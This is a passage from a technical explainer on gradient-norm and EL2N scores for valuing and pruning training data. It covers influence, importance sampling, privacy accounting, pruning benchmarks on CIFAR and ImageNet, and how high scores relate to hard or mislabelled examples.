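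Like the norm, self-influence is never negative. By this measure, training on an example always helps the model fit that example, even when the example is mislabelled and the model is learning the wrong label.

### Four gradients

A training example's gradient norm and its effect can differ widely. To illustrate, a network has two weights, the learning rate is 0.1, and the gradient of a held-out example is (1, 0). The first column lists the gradients of four training examples.

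| Training gradient | Norm | Ceiling on change in held-out loss | Estimated fall in held-out loss | Estimated fall in own loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| (−2, 0) | 2 | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0.4 |
| (0, 2) | 2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.4 |
| (0.5, 0) | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.025 |

The first three examples have equal gradient norms, and the fourth has a much smaller one. Of the first three, one lowers the held-out loss, one raises it by the same amount and one leaves it unchanged. The fourth lowers it by 0.05, so it helps more than two of the three examples with the largest norms. The four steps together also lower the loss by 0.05, so pruning the example with the lowest norm would remove the entire gain.

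The order also depends on the held-out example. If its gradient were (0, 1), the third training example would lower its loss by 0.2 and the other three would have no effect. The ranking by gradient norm would stay the same.

Large gradients tend to produce large effects, whether positive or negative. When Garima and colleagues listed the proponents and opponents of test examples, they filtered out misclassified training examples, because their large gradients made them strong proponents or opponents of many test examples. *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* (2024) notes that outliers with very large gradients can get inflated influence estimates, so the norm still affects estimates that also account for the gradient's direction.

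### Cancellation, curvature and later steps

Besides sign and direction, the ceiling leaves out cancellation between examples. If the examples with gradients (2, 0) and (−2, 0) are in the same minibatch, their gradients cancel and together they don't move the weights, though both norms are 2. The same can happen over a whole run. Suppose a training set has two copies of one photograph, one labelled "cat" and the other "dog". The best compromise is to give each label a probability of one half. The two errors are then as large as they were at the start, and the two gradients are exactly opposite. Both examples can keep high norms to the end of training while their effects on the weights cancel.

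The first equation treats the held-out loss as linear, which ignores curvature. Suppose the loss curves upwards along the first weight, with a second derivative of 10. A step on the example with gradient (2, 0) moves that weight by 0.2, and the loss falls by 0.2 − ½·10·0.2² = 0, because the step overshoots the minimum and lands at the same loss on the other side. The example with gradient (0.5, 0) moves the weight by 0.05 and lowers the loss by 0.0375. With a second derivative of 40, the larger step would raise the loss by 0.6, three times the ceiling of 0.2. The ceiling is reliable only for very small steps, which is why the lemma treats training as continuous.

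The optimiser Adam divides each entry of the gradient by that entry's typical size in recent steps. If the typical sizes are 4 for the first weight and 0.1 for the second, a gradient of (2, 0) becomes (0.5, 0) and a gradient of (0, 2) becomes (0, 20). The two examples have equal gradient norms but move the weights by amounts that differ by a factor of 40. Adam also averages gradients over recent steps, so each step depends partly on earlier examples. Garima and colleagues write that their formula has to change for such optimisers, so any ceiling derived from it has to change too.

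The gradient norm doesn't measure how much of a step's effect survives later training, which may be its largest omission. Suppose a step on s shifts one weight by 0.2, and the average training loss has a second derivative of 2 along that weight. At a learning rate of 0.1, each later step on the rest of the data removes a fifth of the remaining shift, leaving about 1 per cent after 20 steps. Along a weight where the loss is flat, the whole shift would remain, even though the gradient norm is the same in both cases.

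TracIn shares this limitation. It measures an example's effect only at the steps that use it, leaving out how those steps change the others. Garima and colleagues mention an earlier method by Hara, Nitanda and Maehara that uses the matrix of second derivatives to follow an example's effect through minibatches that don't contain it. Lemma 2.2 has the same limitation as TracIn because it compares training with and without s at the same weights, although a run that had never included s would have reached different weights.

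### Sampling by gradient norm

The importance-sampling argument for the norm is older than GraNd and mathematically stronger, but it answers a different question. A minibatch gradient is a noisy estimate of the average gradient over the training set, and less noise means faster training. Ordinary training draws all n examples with equal probability. Importance sampling draws example i with probability p(i) and multiplies its gradient by 1/(n·p(i)) to compensate. The average over many draws is then still the full gradient:

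Σ p(i) · g(i)/(n·p(i)) = (1/n) · Σ g(i)

The probabilities affect only the noise. Adding up the variances of all the gradient's entries gives

variance = (1/n²) · Σ ‖g(i)‖²/p(i) − ‖ḡ‖²

where ḡ is the full gradient. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality again, the first sum is never smaller than the square of Σ‖g(i)‖, and it reaches that minimum when each p(i) is proportional to ‖g(i)‖. Alain, Lamb and colleagues (2015), in *Variance Reduction in SGD by Distributed Importance Sampling*, prove this result, which *Biased Importance Sampling for Deep Neural Network Training* credits to earlier work by Zhao and Zhang.

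Sampling the four gradients in the table with equal probabilities gives a variance of 2.80. The best probabilities are about 0.31 for each of the three long gradients and 0.08 for the short one, which reduce the variance by 15 per cent to 2.38. The sampler then multiplies a long gradient by 0.81 and the short one by 3.25, so every gradient it draws ends up with length 1.625.

That compensation is the reason the argument doesn't concern the value of data. Each example's expected share of the update is p(i) times 1/(n·p(i)), which is 1/n whatever its norm. Katharopoulos and Fleuret (2018), in *Not All Samples Are Created Equal*, make the role of the norm explicit. Writing w for the current weights and w* for the weights that minimise the training loss, they show that the expected fall in the squared distance to w* in one step is

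2η · (w − w*)·ḡ − η² · ‖ḡ‖² − η² · variance

Only the last term depends on how the examples are drawn. The point w* that training moves toward is the best fit to the whole training set, including its wrong labels. The sampler draws the harmful example with gradient (−2, 0) as often as the helpful one with gradient (2, 0), because an accurate estimate of the full gradient requires both.

Data pruning by norm uses the probabilities from importance sampling without the multipliers that compensate for uneven sampling. It sets p(i) to zero for low-norm examples, and no multiplier can restore an example that is never sampled. *Biased Importance Sampling for Deep Neural Network Training* shows that when the probabilities are proportional to the loss instead of the norm, training without a multiplier minimises the average squared loss, which puts more emphasis on the worst-fitted examples. The paper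 presents this as a possible benefit for rare cases, but the variance result does not support that claim.

Katharopoulos and Fleuret report relative reductions in test error of 5 to 17 per cent in a fixed training time. This is consistent with the distinction between speed and value, since a faster optimiser gets further in the same time. Their method replaces the exact gradient norm with an upper bound that can be computed with only a forward pass. For a classifier trained with cross-entropy, the part of the bound that varies between examples is ‖p − y‖, which is EL2N from a single run.

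The best sampling probabilities also change during training. Katharopoulos and Fleuret note that all the norms are about equal in the first iterations, so sampling by norm doesn't help yet, and that a distribution computed once can't be used for the rest of training. Alain and colleagues had a group of machines continually recompute the norms while another machine trained the network. *Exploring Variance Reduction in Importance Sampling for Efficient DNN Training* (2025) estimates the norms from moving statistics and monitors whether sampling with these estimates still beats sampling with equal probabilities.

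Sampling with outdated gradient norms can give a higher variance than sampling uniformly. Suppose two examples had norms of 4 and 1 earlier in training and now have norms of 1 and 2. The variance, before subtracting ‖ḡ‖² (which is the same in every case), is 2.25 when sampling in proportion to the current norms, 2.5 when sampling uniformly, and 5.3 when sampling in proportion to the old norms. An average over a whole run mixes norms from many points in training, so even for sampling it may not be the best choice at any of them.

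### Where a ceiling is enough

The gradient norm is well suited to privacy accounting. Differentially private training adds noise so that an observer can't easily tell whether a particular example was in the training set. Including example s shifts the centre of the noisy gradient sum at each step by g(s). Because the noise is the same in every direction, how easily an observer can detect that shift depends on its length, ‖g(s)‖, and not on its direction.

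Feldman and Zrnic (2020), in *Individual Privacy Accounting via a Rényi Filter*, give the privacy loss from one step in which every example takes part and the noise has standard deviation σ:

privacy loss of s = α · ‖g(s)‖² / (2σ²)

Here α is a setting of the privacy measure. Privacy losses add up over the training steps, so an example's total privacy loss depends on the sum of its squared gradient norms. This sum is the formula for self-influence without the learning rate, which drops out because it scales the gradients and the noise equally. The privacy loss does not depend on whether an example helps or harms the model. In the table, the three long gradients cause equal privacy losses, and the short one causes a sixteenth as much.

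*Beyond Membership* (2025) notes that the cap on gradient length limits every example's contribution. In practice, engineers usually calculate the privacy loss for each example as if its gradient were as long as the cap allows. *INO-SGD* (2026) describes a variant that sets the cap separately for each data owner, with a lower cap for people who want more privacy.

Feldman and Zrnic instead calculate each example's privacy loss from its actual gradient norms and stop using the example once that loss reaches a set limit. Examples with small gradients can then stay in training longer. On handwritten digits, at a strict privacy level, this raised accuracy from 93.3 to 93.6 per cent when the settings were well tuned, and from 84.5 to 92.3 per cent when the maximum length was 1.5 times its best value. The method drops high-norm examples first, which is the reverse of data pruning.

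*Individual Privacy Accounting for Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2022), by Yu, Kamath and colleagues, extended individual accounting to random minibatches, where a larger norm still means a larger privacy loss. They found that most examples are better protected than the worst-case figure suggests, and that examples with a higher training loss tend to be less protected. On CIFAR-10, the average privacy parameter, for which lower is better, was 44.2 per cent higher in the class with the lowest test accuracy than in the class with the highest.

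The norm can also overstate the privacy risk. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2023) point out in *Gradients Look Alike* that when many examples produce nearly the same gradient, removing any one of them would probably change the update little. Accounting for this improved the privacy guarantee more than tenfold for some examples in standard datasets. Usynin and colleagues add that examples with larger norms are often, but not always, more vulnerable to privacy attacks.

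Such an overestimate is acceptable for a privacy guarantee. The guarantee has to hold against any observer, and an upper bound that is too high doesn't break it, though it leads to more noise than necessary or to an example leaving training early. An overestimate is a bigger problem when choosing which examples to keep, because a useless or harmful example can take the place of a helpful one.

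## Can low-scoring examples be discarded without harm?

Low-scoring examples can be discarded from small image datasets with little harm, up to a point. Engineers can drop the lower-scoring half of CIFAR-10 and lose almost no accuracy, but if they drop three-quarters, they do better choosing at random. On ImageNet, choosing by score is at best slightly better than choosing at random. Lemma 2.2 covers the removal of only one example, so it doesn't show whether many can be removed safely.

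### The pruning test

The usual experiment starts by training one or more models on all the data and scoring every example. The experimenters then drop the lowest-scoring share, train a new model from random weights on the rest, and measure its accuracy on held-out data.

The harm done by pruning is the drop in accuracy from a model trained on the full dataset to one trained on the pruned dataset. The second model should also be compared with one trained on a random subset of the same size, to test whether the score helped. Large datasets contain so many similar examples that discarding some at random often lowers accuracy only slightly too.

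*Adaptive Dataset Quantization* (2025) reports CIFAR-10 accuracy of 95.45 per cent with all the data, 94.80 with the half that had the highest EL2N scores and 93.40 with a random half. Discarding the low-scoring half therefore lowered accuracy by 0.65 percentage points, 1.4 points less than discarding a random half did. With only a quarter of the data, selecting by score was worse than selecting at random, giving 80.68 per cent rather than 89.37.

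The length of training also affects the result. Paul and colleagues kept the number of updates fixed. In *Beyond neural scaling laws*, Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues (2022) usually fixed the number of epochs instead, so a model trained on 80 per cent of the data got only 80 per cent of the updates. To test the effect of this, they removed 20 per cent of ImageNet using a different score and then trained for longer. Top-5 accuracy, the share of photographs whose correct label is among the model's five best guesses, rose from 90.20 to 90.56 per cent when they restored 60 per cent of the missing updates. Restoring the rest brought no further gain. Shorter training may therefore explain some of the accuracy that pruning appears to lose, although a difference this small could also be noise.

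### Half of CIFAR-10

Paul and colleagues ran the test on three image datasets. They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and CINIC-10, a set of 180,000 small training images, and the deeper ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100. They averaged all scores over ten runs and retrained four times on each subset, with random seeds not used for scoring.

"Deep Learning on a Data Diet" reports that removing the half of CIFAR-10 with the lowest EL2N scores, computed in the first few epochs, slightly improved accuracy. On CIFAR-100, only a quarter of the examples could be removed, and the paper reports no loss of accuracy in one place and a 1 per cent drop in another. A likely reason for the difference is that CIFAR-100 has only 500 training images per class, compared with 5,000 in CIFAR-10, and so has fewer near-duplicates to discard.

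EL2N scores computed with one network can also be used to choose training data for another. VGG-13, an older design, did equally well on CIFAR-10 subsets chosen with its own scores and on subsets chosen with ResNet-18's. This makes the scoring runs easier to justify, because several later models can use the same scores.

An earlier test was much less encouraging. *Are All Training Examples Created Equal?* ranked images by their gradient norms at the end of a single run. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the high-norm images beat a random subset once the subset held at least 3 per cent of the data. On CIFAR-10, choosing high-norm images gave no reliable advantage, and on CIFAR-100 it did worse than random selection. On ImageNet, it did worse with one network at every subset size tested, and with another it did worse until the subset reached 40 per cent of the data.

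The paper concluded that CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet contain little redundant data. The later result contradicts this for CIFAR-10, where half of the images were redundant, but gradient norms from the end of one training run didn't identify them. The images with the largest norms also differed considerably between networks, though they overlapped more than by chance. Some of that disagreement was probably noise, since the paper scored each network only once.

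### Scores from untrained networks

The most surprising claim in the original 2021 version of *Deep Learning on a Data Diet* was that GraNd worked at initialisation. Gradient norms from untrained networks seemed to pick much better subsets than random selection did. If true, this would have removed the need for a scoring run.

There were good reasons to doubt it. An untrained network treats all classes alike, so averaged over many random starts, a photograph's gradient norm can't depend on whether its label is "cat" or "dog". Kirsch (2023), in *Does 'Deep Learning on a Data Diet' reproduce?*, suspected that the score was measuring something even simpler. For a classifier with a single linear layer and no bias, Goodfellow's formula gives the whole gradient norm as

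‖g‖ = ‖p − y‖ · ‖x‖

where x is the input. With ten classes, an untrained classifier gives each class a probability of about 0.1. The error ‖p − y‖ is then about √(0.9² + 9 · 0.1²) = 0.95 for every image, and only the input norm ‖x‖, the length of the list of pixel values, separates one image from another.

Real networks have many layers, so Kirsch checked the prediction on CIFAR-10 with three codebases. GraNd at initialisation and the input norm had a strong rank correlation in all three. In the two codebases where Kirsch ran the pruning test, neither score beat random selection, and in one of them GraNd at initialisation did worse than random. If the original claim had held, engineers could have pruned datasets using pixel values alone.

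Paul and colleagues could reproduce their old figures only with their old software. Kirsch traced the discrepancy to Flax, the library that loaded their saved weights. When their code requested the checkpoint at step 0, a faulty test in Flax treated the zero as if no step had been given, so Flax loaded the latest checkpoint and the "untrained" networks had already been trained. Flax's developers had fixed the bug in April 2021, but Paul and colleagues didn't know about it and hadn't rerun the experiments. They withdrew the claim in their corrected paper.

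The main results still hold. Kirsch reproduced the pruning results for EL2N at epoch 20, and GraNd at epoch 20 did about as well. The bug does weaken one piece of evidence for averaging over runs, because the comparison of one run with ten used GraNd scores at initialisation. Paul and colleagues made the same comparison with EL2N scores at epoch 10, which the bug didn't affect, and pruning by scores from a single run again worked less well.

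The earliest gradient norms in a training run are weak evidence of an example's difficulty. An equal-weight average over the whole run still includes them, and they tend to be larger than later norms.

### When random selection wins

*Adaptive Dataset Quantization* benchmarks EL2N at pruning levels from moderate to extreme. The table gives test accuracy in per cent. The "spread" rows use the same EL2N scores but select examples from across the score range, using a method explained below.

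| Dataset (accuracy with all data) | Examples kept | 50% removed | 75% removed | 87.5% removed | 93.75% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (95.45) | Random | 93.40 | 89.37 | 80.15 | 77.04 |
| | Highest EL2N | 94.80 | 80.68 | 35.19 | 21.31 |
| | Spread | 95.04 | 91.07 | 87.05 | 75.09 |
| CIFAR-100 (78.21) | Random | 71.07 | 61.72 | 45.19 | 39.71 |
| | Highest EL2N | 68.10 | 31.16 | 20.36 | 8.36 |
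| | Spread | 74.79 | 65.75 | 52.16 | 32.07 |
| ImageNet (73.54) | Random | 70.34 | 63.28 | 53.34 | 50.32 |
| | Highest EL2N | 67.17 | 40.87 | 15.99 | 11.69 |
| | Spread | 68.95 | 64.45 | 57.94 | 45.19 |

Keeping the examples with the highest EL2N scores beats random selection in only one of the twelve comparisons, where half of CIFAR-10 is removed. On ImageNet, it does worse than random selection at every pruning level. *Data Pruning* (2026) also found that random subsets did best at the most extreme pruning levels, and suggests that small training sets need a mix of easy and hard examples.

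Most of the pruning evidence concerns EL2N rather than GraNd. The best reason to apply it to gradient norms as well is Kirsch's finding that the two scores prune similarly on CIFAR-10. In *SubZeroCore*, Moser, Nauen and colleagues (2025) removed 80 per cent of CIFAR-10 and measured 71.1 per cent accuracy with GraNd, compared with 86.6 per cent with the forgetting score, which counts how often the model's answer to an example flips from right to wrong during training. They left GraNd out of their ImageNet comparison because it took too much memory and time. EL2N takes less computation and, as *Coresets from Trajectories* (2025) points out, can reuse predictions logged during training.

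### Lost coverage

Paul and colleagues had already seen accuracy drop sharply at extreme pruning levels with both of their scores. They suggested that keeping only the examples with the largest errors may remove an entire subpopulation that the test data still contain.

The twenty tabbies in the invented cats-and-dogs dataset show how discarding low-scoring examples can do harm. Removing any one tabby would matter little, but all twenty have the same low score, so a fixed cut-off removes them together and accuracy falls by 40 percentage points. A tabby's score does not reflect how many of the others will be removed with it.

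Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Coverage-centric Coreset Selection for High Pruning Rates*, measured this effect on CIFAR-10. For every test image, they found the nearest remaining training image, using distances between the internal features of a network trained on all the data, and averaged those distances. A larger average means worse coverage. They did this for two difficulty scores, one of which was the forgetting score:

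| Share of CIFAR-10 removed | Average distance, random | Average distance, highest forgetting scores | Accuracy, random | Accuracy, highest forgetting scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.496 | 0.492 | 94.33 | 95.36 |
| 50% | 0.509 | 0.511 | 93.40 | 95.29 |
| 70% | 0.532 | 0.551 | 90.94 | 90.56 |
| 80% | 0.552 | 0.580 | 87.98 | 62.74 |
| 90% | 0.589 | 0.631 | 79.04 | 34.03 |

Coverage and accuracy worsen together, as the explanation predicts. Zheng and colleagues also prove an upper bound on the loss that grows with the distance to the nearest kept example, assuming that the loss changes smoothly and that the model fits the kept examples perfectly. But compared with a random subset, when 90 per cent of examples are discarded, the average distance is only 7 per cent larger while accuracy is less than half as high, so distance alone probably doesn't explain such a large drop.

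Pruning can also change which answer best fits the remaining data. Suppose a model can't tell apart 100 photographs, of which 90 are cats and 10 are dogs. Trained on all of them, it gives "cat" a probability of 0.9. Each cat then has an EL2N score of 0.14 and each dog 1.27, so the highest-scoring 10 per cent are all dogs. A model trained only on that subset labels every such photograph "dog" and is wrong nine times out of ten. The result would be the same with a million photographs in the same proportions.

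*Data pruning and neural scaling laws* (Ayed and Hayou, 2023) generalizes this argument. When a score-based rule keeps a fixed share of a growing dataset, the distribution of the kept examples converges to one that differs from the original. Training then approaches the best fit to this pruned distribution. If no best fit to the pruned distribution is also a best fit to the original, some excess error remains no matter how much data there is. Random pruning leaves the distribution unchanged, so its excess error goes to zero as the dataset grows.

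They say the problem occurs when r is 30 per cent or less, in line with earlier experiments, and illustrate it with GraNd in logistic regression. They propose filling part of the data budget, for instance 10 per cent, with randomly chosen examples and the rest with those GraNd selects. This improved results on toy problems, but they don't claim that it beats random pruning in general.

### Choosing across the score range

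Zheng and colleagues instead keep some examples at nearly every level of difficulty. Their method discards a share of the hardest examples, divides the remaining score range into 50 bands of equal width, and splits the budget (the number of examples to keep) equally among the bands. It chooses at random within each band. If a band has too few examples, the method takes all of them and shares the unused budget among the other bands.

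Suppose 1,000 examples fall into four bands of 700, 200, 80 and 20, from lowest to highest, and the budget is 100 examples. The table leaves out the initial removal of the hardest examples.

| Selection rule | Lowest band (700) | Second band (200) | Third band (80) | Highest band (20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest scores | 0 | 0 | 80 | 20 |
| Random, on average | 70 | 20 | 8 | 2 |
| Equal budget per band | 27 | 27 | 26 | 20 |

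The band method still favours hard examples more than random selection does, but it no longer removes all the easy ones. Using forgetting scores, the full method reached 85.7 per cent accuracy with 90 per cent of CIFAR-10 removed, compared with 79.04 per cent for random selection.

Both parts of the method were necessary. Using the bands without first removing the hard examples gave only 59.35 per cent. Removing the hard examples without using the bands gave 80.62 per cent, slightly better than random selection. Paul and colleagues also found that leaving out the very highest-scoring examples helps under heavy pruning.

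The best share of hardest examples to discard depends on the dataset and the pruning level. At 90 per cent pruning, it was 30 per cent for CIFAR-10 and 50 per cent for CIFAR-100. Zheng and colleagues found these values by trying shares in steps of 10 percentage points, training a model for each one. Repeating this search on a new dataset uses up some of the computation that pruning was meant to save.

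Spreading the choice does not always help either. In the EL2N benchmark above, it beats random selection on both CIFAR datasets until 93.75 per cent of the data are removed, when it falls behind. On ImageNet, it beats random selection when 75 or 87.5 per cent are removed, but loses at 50 and 93.75 per cent. With 93.75 per cent removed, random selection beats every other method in the benchmark on ImageNet, including the one that *Adaptive Dataset Quantization* proposes.

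A simpler way to get some of the same benefit is to sample examples with probability proportional to their scores. *Are All Training Examples Created Equal?* did this with gradient norms on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet and got accuracies close to those of random subsets. This avoided the damage of keeping only the examples with the largest norms, but it didn't improve on random selection enough to justify computing the norms.

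### ImageNet and the size of the starting set

Most pruning scores came from work on small datasets. Sorscher and colleagues tested ten of them on ImageNet with ResNet-50, including EL2N computed from one model and from 20 models. The table gives top-5 accuracy for four of their eleven selection methods. The model trained on all the data reached 90.85%.

| Selection | 90% kept | 80% kept | 70% kept | 60% kept |
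|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 89.82 | 89.88 | 89.11 | 88.21 |
| EL2N, 1 model | 90.53 | 90.31 | 89.82 | 88.48 |
| EL2N, 20 models | 90.35 | 89.70 | 90.35 | 88.67 |
| Memorization score | 90.21 | 90.66 | 89.84 | 89.03 |

EL2N from one model beats random selection at every level, by 0.5 percentage points on average. This gain is small, since retraining the same model with different random seeds changes its accuracy by about half a point in either direction, and each EL2N figure comes from a single retrained model. Random noise probably also explains why the random subset seems to do better with 80 per cent of the data than with 90.

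Averaging EL2N over 20 models gave no visible benefit on ImageNet, although averaging clearly helped on CIFAR-10. The memorization score did slightly better than EL2N overall, but estimating it takes thousands of training runs. Sorscher and colleagues conclude that most existing scores transfer poorly to ImageNet. They add that ImageNet's creators had already filtered out uninformative images, which leaves less to prune.

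They also offer a theory of when hard examples are the right ones to keep. It uses perceptrons, which are classifiers that separate two classes with a flat boundary. A "teacher" perceptron labels random inputs, a briefly trained "probe" ranks them by distance from its own boundary, and a "student" learns from those that remain after some are discarded. Inputs close to the probe's boundary count as hard.

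Keeping the hardest examples gives a lower test error than keeping a random subset if there are many inputs for each weight. With few inputs per weight, it gives a higher error, and the student does better with the easiest examples. The student can learn roughly where the boundary lies from easy examples, and then use hard ones to refine it. Sorscher and colleagues found the same reversal with EL2N and ResNet-18 when they varied the initial amount of CIFAR-10 data. A pruning percentage that is safe for one dataset may therefore not be safe for a smaller one.

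This fits another of their results. A vision transformer, a different type of image network, was first trained on a much larger collection of photographs. It then performed as well with only 10 per cent of CIFAR-10, chosen by EL2N, as with the whole dataset. Presumably it had already learned from the earlier photographs what a network otherwise learns from easy examples.

Test error normally falls as a power of the number of training examples, so each further improvement requires many times more data. The theory also predicts that, with a perfect ranking and harsher pruning as the dataset grows, error could fall exponentially with the number of examples kept. An imperfect ranking limits this gain. If the probe's boundary is 10 degrees away from the teacher's, keeping less than 24 per cent of a very large dataset brings no further improvement, and at 20 degrees the limit is 46 per cent.

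This differs from Ayed and Hayou's conclusion that score-based pruning can't improve on the power law without some correction, because the two analyses make different assumptions. In the perceptron model, the teacher classifies every input correctly, so it fits any subset perfectly, however skewed. Real datasets contain ambiguous photographs and wrong labels, as in the example with 90 cats and 10 dogs, so a skewed subset can have a different best fit from the full dataset.

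### Losses in individual classes

Overall accuracy can hide large drops in accuracy on a few classes. If accuracy on one of ImageNet's 1,000 classes fell by 50 percentage points, overall accuracy would fall by only 0.05 points.

High gradient norms concentrate in certain classes. *Are All Training Examples Created Equal?* found many cats and dogs among the 5 per cent of CIFAR-10 images with the largest norms. The imbalance was stronger on CIFAR-100, and the paper suggests it as one reason for the poor pruning results there. Some of the largest norms also belonged to groups of similar pictures, such as distant birds in one network and objects on white backgrounds in another.

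Sorscher and colleagues measured class imbalance on ImageNet by taking pairs of classes and dividing the size of the smaller by that of the larger. Random pruning kept the classes balanced, but pruning by any of the scores they tested made them less equal in size, whether it removed the easy images or the hard ones. This happened because in many classes nearly all the images had low scores, while in others nearly all had high ones.

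Their correction guarantees each class at least half the images it would have if pruning removed the same share of every class. ImageNet has about 1,280 training images per class, so removing 40 per cent of every class would leave 768 in each, and the guaranteed minimum is 384. The ImageNet results in the table above include this correction, and accuracy was lower without it. The correction may partly explain why EL2N looks better there than in the 2025 benchmark, though the two studies also removed different amounts of data and measured accuracy differently.

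Removing 20 per cent of ImageNet using EL2N and two other scores changed accuracy little for most classes. The classes on which the model trained on the full dataset was weakest lost slightly more accuracy than the others, so pruning slightly widened existing differences. The experiment didn't test heavier pruning, where the coverage results suggest the risk is much greater.

### The telecom study

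Bothe and colleagues are the only ones among these studies to test the averaged gradient-norm score itself. They used it on three datasets:

| Dataset | Task | Share of data kept | Reported error | Change in emissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internet activity in Milan | Forecast the next reading | 68% | Comparable to the full model | −38% |
| Measurements from 249 base station sites | Forecast from traffic and energy data | 74% | Comparable to the full model | −39% |
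| Simulated 5G radio links to moving vehicles | Predict the beam's direction | 75% for elevation, 90% for azimuth | Better for elevation, equal for azimuth | −15% |

The results are averages over five runs. On the Milan data, the best results came from keeping 80 per cent of 5,000 examples, 70 per cent of 50,000 and 65 per cent of 300,000, which is consistent with larger datasets being more redundant. Training time fell by about 3, 16 and 21 seconds respectively.

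Their figures for forecasting error are harder to interpret. They list improvements of 2.71, 21.03 and 28.35 in mean absolute error (the average distance between forecast and actual value) without giving a unit. These are presumably percentages, since the data lie between 0 and 1. But a 28 per cent lower error would be a large improvement, and elsewhere they describe the two models' forecasts as almost identical.

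They also call keeping 68 per cent of the data a 28 per cent reduction, when it is 32. The percentages they list as tried are all multiples of 10, so they include neither 68 nor 74. They describe a training set and a test set but no validation set for choosing the percentage. If they chose the best of nine sizes by its test error, the result will look somewhat better than it would on new data.

The energy figures leave out the scoring run. In the first two datasets, emissions fell proportionally more than the amount of data. They fell by 38 per cent with 32 per cent less data in the first, and by 39 per cent with 26 per cent less in the second. If energy use is proportional to the number of examples, something besides the smaller dataset must have contributed.

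The most serious gap is that Bothe and colleagues compare their selection only with the full dataset, not with random subsets. Their results therefore show that these datasets contain redundant examples, but not that the gradient norm identifies them. In the Milan task, the model forecasts the next reading from the current one alone, so it only has to learn how one number depends on another. It might learn this just as well from a random two-thirds of the 300,000 pairs. If so, the operator could skip the scoring run and save the energy that run uses too.

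## Do high scores mark hard and mislabelled examples rather than useful ones?

A high score mostly marks an example that the model keeps getting wrong. Some of these examples are rare cases that the model needs, and others are mislabelled. Examples that the model depends on can also score low, because the model learned them quickly.

### How long the model stays wrong

For a linear classifier, the link between score and error is exact. In logistic regression, which predicts a single probability p for a label y of 1 or 0, the gradient norm is the error times the input norm:

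‖g‖ = |p − y| · ‖x‖

The input is the same in every epoch, so the averaged gradient-norm score is the input norm times the average error. The table shows three invented examples over five epochs. The last row repeats the first with an input that has five times the norm.

| Example | Error in epochs 1 to 5 | Average error | Input norm | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.5, 0.2, 0.1, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.18 | 1 | 0.18 |
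| Hard but learned | 0.6, 0.6, 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.42 | 1 | 0.42 |
| Mislabelled | 0.5, 0.8, 0.9, 0.9, 0.8 | 0.78 | 1 | 0.78 |
| Easy, long input | 0.5, 0.2, 0.1, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.18 | 5 | 0.90 |

In the first epoch, the mislabelled example has the same error as the easy one. The mislabelled example's error then grows as the model learns from correctly labelled examples that look like it. By the last epoch, the hard example's error is almost as low as the easy one's. The average separates all three clearly because it depends on how long each error lasted.

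The easy example with the long input gets the highest score, although the model fits both easy examples equally well. Kirsch found the same factor behind the scores of untrained networks. Rescaling all inputs to the same length removes the problem in a linear model. In a deep network, the lengths of the logit gradients have a similar effect and also vary between examples.

With two classes, a wrong prediction means an error of at least 0.5, so the share of epochs in which the model gets an example wrong is at most twice the average error. For the easy example, that is at most 36 per cent, or no more than one of the five epochs. At equal input norms, a low score therefore means that the model was mostly right, but an example can score high without often being misclassified. An example with a constant error of 0.45 would outrank the hard one, even though the model classifies it correctly in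 every epoch.

### Forgetting events

The forgetting score from the pruning experiments measures difficulty more directly. It counts forgetting events, which Toneva, Sordoni and colleagues (2018) define in *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning* as changes from a correct to an incorrect prediction between two consecutive updates. An example is unforgettable if the model learns it and never gets it wrong again. In practice, Toneva and colleagues check an example only when it comes up in a minibatch.

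Paul and colleagues connect the number of forgetting events to the gradient norm in their simplified model with one output and fixed logit gradients. Each forgetting event leaves the model with a wrong answer, so an example can't have more forgetting events than wrong answers. The number of wrong answers can't exceed twice the summed error. An example that the model forgets many times must therefore have a large summed error and, for a given logit gradient, a high score.

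The reverse doesn't hold. The mislabelled example in the table has the highest average gradient norm but no forgetting events, because the model never learns it. A count of forgetting events alone would rank it with the easiest examples, which is why the definition of "unforgettable" excludes examples that the model never learns.

In real networks, Paul and colleagues report that gradient norms from the first few epochs, averaged over several runs, correlate strongly with forgetting scores. Forgetting scores take time to settle. In a 200-epoch run on CIFAR-10, Toneva and colleagues found that after about 25 epochs the scores agreed well with later ones, and the agreement levelled off after 75. The correlation is good evidence that gradient norms measure difficulty, but it doesn't show that the most difficult examples are the most valuable, which Paul and colleagues tested separately.

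### The top of the ranking

"Deep Learning on a Data Diet" sorted the CIFAR-10 training images by EL2N at epoch 10 and trained ResNet-18 separately on different windows of the ranking, each containing 20,000 images (40 per cent). The first window held the lowest-scoring images, and each later one started higher in the ranking. If the highest-scoring images were the most useful, the last window would have given the best accuracy.

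Accuracy rose as the window moved to higher scores, until the window reached the very highest. The best window left out about 500 of the top-scoring images, 1 per cent of the dataset. High-scoring images were therefore mostly useful, and only the most extreme ones lowered accuracy. This effect of the extreme images was weaker when the window covered more of the data, presumably because 500 images matter less in a larger set.

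Paul and colleagues then gave random labels to a random 10 per cent of the training images and repeated the test. The best window now excluded more of the top-scoring images. That makes sense, since dropping only 500 images would remove at most a tenth of the 5,000 random labels. How many top-scoring images to exclude therefore depends on how many labels are wrong, which people who collect data seldom know.

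The highest-scoring images in the original ranking included some that were unrepresentative of their class, some with odd angles or unusual backgrounds, and some with doubtful labels. That ranking used EL2N scores from one point in training. A ranking by average gradient norm could be even more mixed at the top, because it can also include well-fitted examples with large gradients.

A second measurement suggests that networks make little progress on the highest-scoring examples. Paul and colleagues took groups of 100 images with neighbouring scores and computed the dot products between their logit gradients, which determine how training on one image affects the others. They then measured how much the pattern of dot products changed from one epoch to the next. It changed faster in higher-scoring groups, but when the data included random labels, the rate of change dropped sharply in the very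 highest-scoring groups. They suggest that the network learns from hard images but may stop learning from some that are too hard.

### Searching for wrong labels

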